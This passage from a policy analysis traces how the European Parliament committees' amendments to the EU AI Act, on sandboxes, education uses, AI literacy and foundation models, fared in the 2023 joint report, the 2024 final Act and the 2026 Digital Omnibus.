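- It can register its system provisionally and get help with compliance research, standards, certification and assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights. It also gets access to EU testing facilities, grant portals and lists of investors.
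- It tests the system under a specific plan. If the test reveals a significant risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy or the environment, the firm has to reduce the risk immediately or the test stops.
- It can ask a local Digital Innovation Hub, one of the EU's support centres for businesses, for guidance on whether its product complies. The guidance is not binding.

After leaving the sandbox, the start-up would still have to comply with the Act. ITRE did not promise that a system would count as compliant because it had been through a sandbox, and it kept the Commission's rule that participants remain liable for harm to others. The main benefit was advice before release, when changes are cheaper.

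The programme would start small, and the Commission would launch each later phase only after the previous one had succeeded. In a later phase, the programme would help countries run separate sandboxes for AI in physical products and for stand-alone software.

ITRE wrote in recital 72a that it was desirable to make sandboxes obligatory "as a next step", but its articles did not make them so. The Commission would have had to set up the programme, but a member state could still have decided not to open a sandbox. Firms in that country would have depended on getting a place in another country's sandbox.

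### What Kolaja wanted and what CULT adopted

In *Russia demonstrates how AI can be abused*, Kolaja named remote biometric recognition, the monitoring of exams and AI in the media as his priorities for the negotiations. On 15 March 2022 he warned against giving a government a "blank cheque" to track and persecute its citizens, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Marcel Kolaja calls for a ban on facial recognition* (2022).

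The introduction to the adopted opinion, in the version the European Parliament published in June, still reflects those aims. In it, Kolaja proposes banning remote biometric identification in public places altogether and extending the ban on social scoring to private bodies. He also proposes classifying four more uses of AI as high-risk: monitoring students during tests, choosing their field of study, creating or disseminating machine-written news, and recommending or ranking audiovisual content.

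The amendments are much more modest. They add only the two uses in education to Annex III and leave the banned practices in Article 5 unchanged. European Pirates' *AI Act* (2022), a press release from Kolaja's party, explains that most of the shadow rapporteurs thought Article 5 was outside the opinion's scope and left it to IMCO and LIBE.

CULT might still have widened one ban by changing a definition. The Commission's Article 5 restricted police use of live biometric identification in "publicly accessible" spaces, which the Commission defined as physical places. CULT deleted "physical" from the definition and explained in recital 9 that virtual places counted too. The ban could then have covered identifying people live in an open online meeting, for example, but the exceptions that Kolaja objected to would have remained.

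CULT's proposed Article 52(3a) would require providers and users of systems that recommend, disseminate or order news or creative content to disclose the main parameters behind moderation and personalised suggestions. A streaming service would have to explain how it chooses films for a viewer, but would not need the risk management, documentation and human oversight required of high-risk systems.

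CULT's amendment does not clearly extend the new transparency duties to systems that create machine-generated news, although IEU Monitoring (2022) reported that it did. CULT added text to the deepfake rule, which applies only to content that falsely appears authentic, so a newspaper could have published an accurate football report written by software without having to label it. CULT also had no special right to defend its news rule in plenary, because it had put the rule in Article 52, which JURI reportedly controlled.

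### Which school software becomes high-risk

CULT proposed extending the education rules to every kind of institution from childcare to adult learning. For the secondary school, the result would have been as follows.

| Use of the software | Commission's proposal | CULT's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which applicants to admit | High-risk | High-risk |
| Marking essays and exams | High-risk | High-risk |
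| Watching students for cheating during a test | Not named | High-risk |
| Deciding which subjects or programme a student follows | Not named | High-risk |
| Checking exam papers for plagiarism | Not named | Not high-risk, under recital 35 |
| Planning the timetable | Not named | Not named |

Kolaja argued that exam monitoring should be included because passing or failing makes a "huge difference" to a student. He gave the example of software trained mainly on lighter skin that mistakes a darker hand for a dark object and reports the student for cheating. Software classified as high-risk would still have been allowed, but the provider would have had to examine its data for this kind of bias and design the system so that people could oversee it.

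Kolaja feared software that recommended only boys for computing courses. CULT's wording may not cover his own example, since it applies to systems "determining" what students study. If the software only makes suggestions and a teacher decides, the provider could argue that the software doesn't determine what students study.

CULT's exception for plagiarism checks is harder to justify. A false accusation of copying can make a student fail an exam, just as a false report from a camera can. CULT may have thought that a teacher can easily compare two texts, but it gave no reason. The exception also appears only in a recital, while Annex III itself covers systems for "assessing students", so a plagiarism checker that lowered marks automatically would probably have been high-risk despite the recital.

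Outside education, CULT proposed adding telecommunications to the critical infrastructure category of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, and the monitoring of workplace rules to the employment category. It also wanted the Commission to consider harm to democracy, the rule of law and the environment when adding uses to the list. The opinion is inconsistent about how often the Commission should check the list, since Article 7 requires an annual assessment and recital 86a asks for a review at least every six months.

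CULT's Article 4a set nine principles for all AI systems, including social responsibility and a small environmental footprint. Unlike JURI's similar article, it did not make the principles voluntary for ordinary systems. The Commission's Article 71 allowed fines for breaking any obligation in the Act, so a company could in theory have been fined because an ordinary chatbot did too little to reduce social inequality. CULT probably did not intend this, and the principle is too vague for an authority to enforce fairly.

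### AI literacy

All three committees used the term "AI literacy", which was not in the Commission's proposal. The Industry committee (ITRE) made the most limited use of the term. It defined AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to comply with the Act and enforce it, and asked member states in a recital to include it in their initiatives for small firms, but it did not require anyone to train staff.

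CULT and JURI each proposed an Article 4b, and the two are almost identical. Providers and users would have to ensure that their staff, and others operating AI on their behalf, had sufficient AI literacy. Training would cover how systems work, their benefits, and how severe and likely their harms are. It would also have to take account of the people affected. A school using exam-monitoring software, for example, would have to prepare teachers for errors that are more common with some students. CULT voted first, but that does not show which committee wrote the article.

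The committees differed more on the purpose of AI literacy. JURI and ITRE used the same definition, which tied literacy to compliance and enforcement. CULT's definition had no such limit, and its recital 14b called for the critical thinking that citizens need to recognise harmful or manipulative uses of AI. JURI either borrowed much of that recital or drew on the same source. Like CULT, it wanted literacy for "citizens of all ages", but in place of critical thinking it described the skills that providers and users need to follow the Act.

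CULT's wider aim had little legal force, because a school's duty would have covered its teachers but not its students, who would have depended on a general promise by the EU and member states to promote AI literacy. CULT repeated the duty on providers and users in several other articles. One was Article 69 on codes of conduct, where the duty was meant to help them comply with the article's obligations, although the article contained none. Neither committee said how much training was "sufficient", beyond saying that it should help people comply with the Act, so a school could not have known in advance whether an afternoon's course for its teachers was enough.

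## Which of these amendments entered the joint report of 2023?

IMCO and LIBE adopted their joint report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The two lead committees copied JURI's and ITRE's text almost word for word where those committees reportedly had exclusive competence. Elsewhere they chose which amendments to use and usually rewrote them. The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to BIA's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*. Parliament and the Council then removed or narrowed many of the changes the three committees had secured, in talks that produced the final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

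The table compares the main proposals with the joint report, which the European Parliament (2023) published on 22 May, and with the Act as it stood in 2024. "Introduction only" means that Kolaja made a proposal in the introduction to CULT's opinion but the committee adopted no amendment on it.

| Proposal | Committee | Joint report (2023) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles for all AI | JURI, CULT | Altered: "best efforts" only | Recital only |
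| AI literacy of staff | JURI, CULT | Taken over with small edits | Kept (Article 4) |
| Right to an explanation | JURI | Altered: high-risk systems only | Kept, for most Annex III uses (Article 86) |
| Right to complain and go to court | JURI | Taken over | Complaint kept (Article 85), court remedy dropped |
| Duties along the supply chain | JURI | Altered: separate rules for foundation models | Altered: Article 25, and Articles 53 to 55 for general-purpose models |
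| Open-source exemption | JURI | Altered: excludes foundation models | Kept, with exceptions |
| Research exemption | All three | JURI's version, minus real-world testing | Kept, plus an exemption for purely scientific systems |
| Business-to-business exemption | JURI | Dropped | None |
| Deleting the military exclusion | JURI | Dropped | Exclusion extended to defence and national security |
| Independent AI Board | JURI | Altered: independent AI Office | AI Office inside the Commission, Board of member states |
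| Incident reports within 72 hours | JURI | Taken over | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases |
| OECD-style definition of AI | ITRE | Altered: same model, different wording | Kept in a revised form |
| "Best possible efforts" on data quality | ITRE | Altered: data "vetted for errors" | Altered: error-free and complete "to the best extent possible" |
| EU sandbox programme | ITRE | Altered: a sandbox in every country, EU ones optional | Much the same (Article 57) |
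| Registration of every high-risk use | ITRE | Altered: public bodies and the largest platforms | Public bodies only |
| Exam monitoring as high-risk | CULT | Taken over | Kept |
| Choosing a field of study as high-risk | CULT | Altered: level of education | As in the joint report |
| Disclosure for news and recommender systems | CULT | Dropped, but the largest social media recommenders become high-risk | Recommenders dropped, label for some AI-written news |
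| Ban on private social scoring | CULT, introduction only | Included | Kept |
| Full ban on remote biometric identification | CULT, introduction only | Live use banned, one exception for recorded footage | Live police use allowed in listed cases |

### Articles under exclusive competence

Articles 13, 14 and 52 in the joint report have the same wording as in JURI's opinion, including its mistakes. JURI's Article 52(2), in the version from the European Parliament, cites "Regulation (EU) 2016/1725" and "Directive (EU) 2016/280" instead of 2018/1725 and 2016/680. The joint report repeats both errors in Article 52, although it cites both laws correctly in Article 2. It also keeps a stray comma from JURI's sentence about the stop button.

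The lead committees also changed "user" of an AI system to "deployer" almost everywhere, but they left "user" in Articles 13, 14 and 52. The word also remains in Articles 15 and 55, the two that ITRE reportedly controlled. That supports eco's account of ITRE's exclusive share, although the pattern is not perfect, because "user" still appears in one criterion in Article 7.

The joint report adopted ITRE's Article 15, including "security by design and by default" and the doubtful "should" in place of "shall". The lead committees made one necessary change by giving the job of bringing measurement bodies together to their new AI Office instead of the Board, which they were replacing. The next paragraph still gives the Board a role in cybersecurity.

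The joint report copied JURI's Article 52 on deepfakes, but its own definition of a deepfake doesn't match. Article 52 covers text and applies only if the person shown did not consent. The definition, which the lead committees added in Article 3, leaves out text and has no condition about consent. A fake written statement by a minister would therefore need a label under Article 52 without being a deepfake under Article 3.

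The lead committees thus took over the exclusive amendments essentially unchanged. Some bargaining may have come earlier, since Rule 57 tells the rapporteurs to try to agree before the votes. The real renegotiation came with the Council, which Parliament's internal division of work did not bind. In the final Act:

- The stop button must bring a system to a halt "in a safe state", without JURI's exception for performance.
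- Companies must tell people about emotion recognition, but the Act has no consent rule of its own.
- The longer notice for chatbots is gone, and deepfakes again include objects, places and events.
- People must still get the required information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure", which is JURI's phrase.
- Labels on artistic works still must not "hamper the display" of the work, also JURI's wording.

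### What the lead committees chose to keep

Outside the articles under exclusive competence, JURI's amendment on AI literacy is the one that most closely matches the joint report. JURI's opinion, the joint report and the final Act all require a "sufficient level of AI literacy of their staff and other persons" operating AI for a company. The lead committees cut the requirement to teach how severe and likely the possible harms are. The final Act's definition of AI literacy also closely follows JURI's recital 14b, including the phrase "informed deployment" and the reference to awareness of "opportunities and risks".

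The joint report weakened the general principles further. JURI wrote that operators "shall respect" them. Under the joint report, operators "shall make their best efforts" to do so, and the principles create no new obligations. In the final Act, the principles appear only in a recital, and a company can adopt them through a voluntary code.

The joint report adopted JURI's research exemption, including the condition that the work respect "fundamental rights and the applicable Union law". The lead committees excluded testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, so a university could use it to test essay-marking software on old essays but not in a working classroom. They also wanted the Commission to prevent abuse of the exemption, but their hasty edit of JURI's sentence left a grammatical error: the Commission "is empowered to may adopt" further rules. A recital excludes systems built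 solely for scientific research from the Act, much as ITRE had proposed, but no article in the joint report does so.

ITRE had less success with its amendments on data. The lead committees kept its phrase "appropriately vetted for errors" and its defence of technical feasibility, but they dropped "best possible efforts" and restored the requirement that data be as complete as possible. A provider of biased marking software could no longer answer simply that it had tried to find better data, though it could still argue that better data were not technically feasible. The final Act did not include that defence.

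On sandboxes, the lead committees reversed ITRE's emphasis. Every member state would need at least one sandbox, and the Commission would play the "complementary role" that ITRE had described. The committees also gave firms more than ITRE had. A system that met the requirements on leaving the sandbox would count as compliant, and a firm that followed the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith would not be fined under the Act. Only the protection from fines reached the final Act in full.

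Under the joint report, a public school would have to register its use of high-risk marking software, but registration would be optional for a private school. The lead committees added exam monitoring to Annex III, though they made Annex III uses high-risk only if they posed a "significant risk" of harm. They also went further than CULT by banning systems that infer emotions in schools. Kolaja's example of biased course recommendations still fits badly, because the relevant new entry covers the level of education a student can reach, not the subject.

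CULT's attempt to include virtual places in the biometric rules failed, since the joint report still defines a publicly accessible space as a "physical place".

### Foundation models and ChatGPT

JURI's Article 23a applied most of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes. The lead committees separated such systems from the models underneath them. They defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Article 28b of the European Parliament report applies to every such model, whatever customers do with it. Before release, the developer has to:

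- deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document those it cannot remove;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- test the model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts involved;
- limit energy use once standards exist, and make consumption measurable;
- write documentation that lets other companies meet their own duties, set up quality management and register the model.

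Developers of models that generate text, images, audio or video must also tell people that they are dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament's press release, which BIA reposted, described the first duty as disclosing that content was AI-generated. The article itself refers only to the notice for people interacting with an AI system.

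Under the joint report, a recruitment firm that adapts a question-answering system to screen applicants becomes the provider if the adaptation is a substantial modification. The developer of the general-purpose system then stops being the provider of that particular tool. JURI would have kept the developer responsible as well. The joint report is closer to Maydell's abandoned draft on this point, except that it requires the developer to hand over documentation and give technical access or other help. If the system is built on a foundation model, the model's developer also has duties under Article 28b. If the recruitment firm is small, unfair contract terms that a supplier imposed on it would not bind it.

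Article 28b avoids two of JURI's drafting problems. It covers models offered "as a service", so developers can't avoid its duties by selling access through an API, and it expressly includes open-source models. But its sentence on risks, which requires developers to "demonstrate" something about identifying and reducing them, is missing a verb, so it is unclear how much reduction they must prove. The article would also impose the same duties on a volunteer project as on the largest companies.

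OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022, almost three months after JURI's vote, so the release cannot explain Article 23a. The Council had also been working on general-purpose AI since 2021, and in December 2022 it proposed imposing some requirements through later implementing acts, according to *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023), a note from Parliament's research service (EPRS).

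ChatGPT probably explains why the lead committees went further. In the S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, Benifei called it a "wake-up call", and his group took credit for extending the Act to such systems. A party's account of its own success is weak evidence, but Article 28b supports this explanation. Its duties on illegal output and copyrighted training data address problems that ChatGPT had made familiar, and JURI's article contains neither duty.

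### Who came up with what?

Apart from the copied errors, similar wording is uncertain evidence that the opinions influenced the joint report. Benifei and Tudorache's draft of April 2022 came before all three adopted opinions. In June 2022, Voss and other members also tabled amendments directly in IMCO and LIBE. A sentence that Voss supported could have reached the joint report through his own amendment, even if nobody in those committees had read JURI's opinion.

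The rapporteurs' April draft already contained a right to complain to a supervisory authority and a duty on public bodies to register their uses of high-risk AI. JURI did not originate the complaint right, although the joint report shares some of JURI's wording on authorities that fail to deal with a complaint. The lead committees extended the registration duty to the largest platforms but did not adopt ITRE's proposal to apply it to everyone. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* reported that the draft also had a longer list of high-risk uses than the Commission's proposal, so CULT was not alone in proposing additions to Annex III.

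JURI is a more likely source of the right to an explanation. Both its opinion and the joint report call for companies to consider the "expertise and knowledge of the average consumer" when explaining a decision. JURI's Article 13 also refers to a right to an explanation in Article 68(c), although JURI's opinion puts that right in Article 69c. The joint report puts it in Article 68c, so the reference is correct there. JURI may have drafted its articles under the lead committees' numbering and then moved them without correcting the references.

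The definition of AI is weaker evidence of ITRE's influence, because ITRE's opinion and the joint report both drew on the OECD's wording. The joint report's definition does not include ITRE's own additions, which were a definition of autonomy and the word "content". ITRE may have helped persuade the lead committees to follow the OECD, but they did not use its text.

The CULT and JURI opinions contained almost the same article on AI literacy, so readers cannot tell from the joint report which one the lead committees followed. The bans on private social scoring and live biometric identification cannot have come from CULT's opinion, because CULT never adopted those bans.

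### How the surviving provisions stand now

The final Act's bans and literacy duty began to apply on 2 February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. Like Article 28b, these rules apply whether or not anyone uses a model for a high-risk purpose. All developers must respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, but most open-source developers don't have to write the technical documentation. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

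The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, so providers of recruitment and exam-monitoring software do not yet have to meet the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight that ITRE and JURI helped to write.

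In its Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission sought to replace companies' literacy duty with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training. The 2024 wording of Article 4 is therefore no longer a reliable guide to what companies must do. The Commission also proposed an EU-level sandbox run by its AI Office, similar to the central programme Maydell wanted in March 2022.
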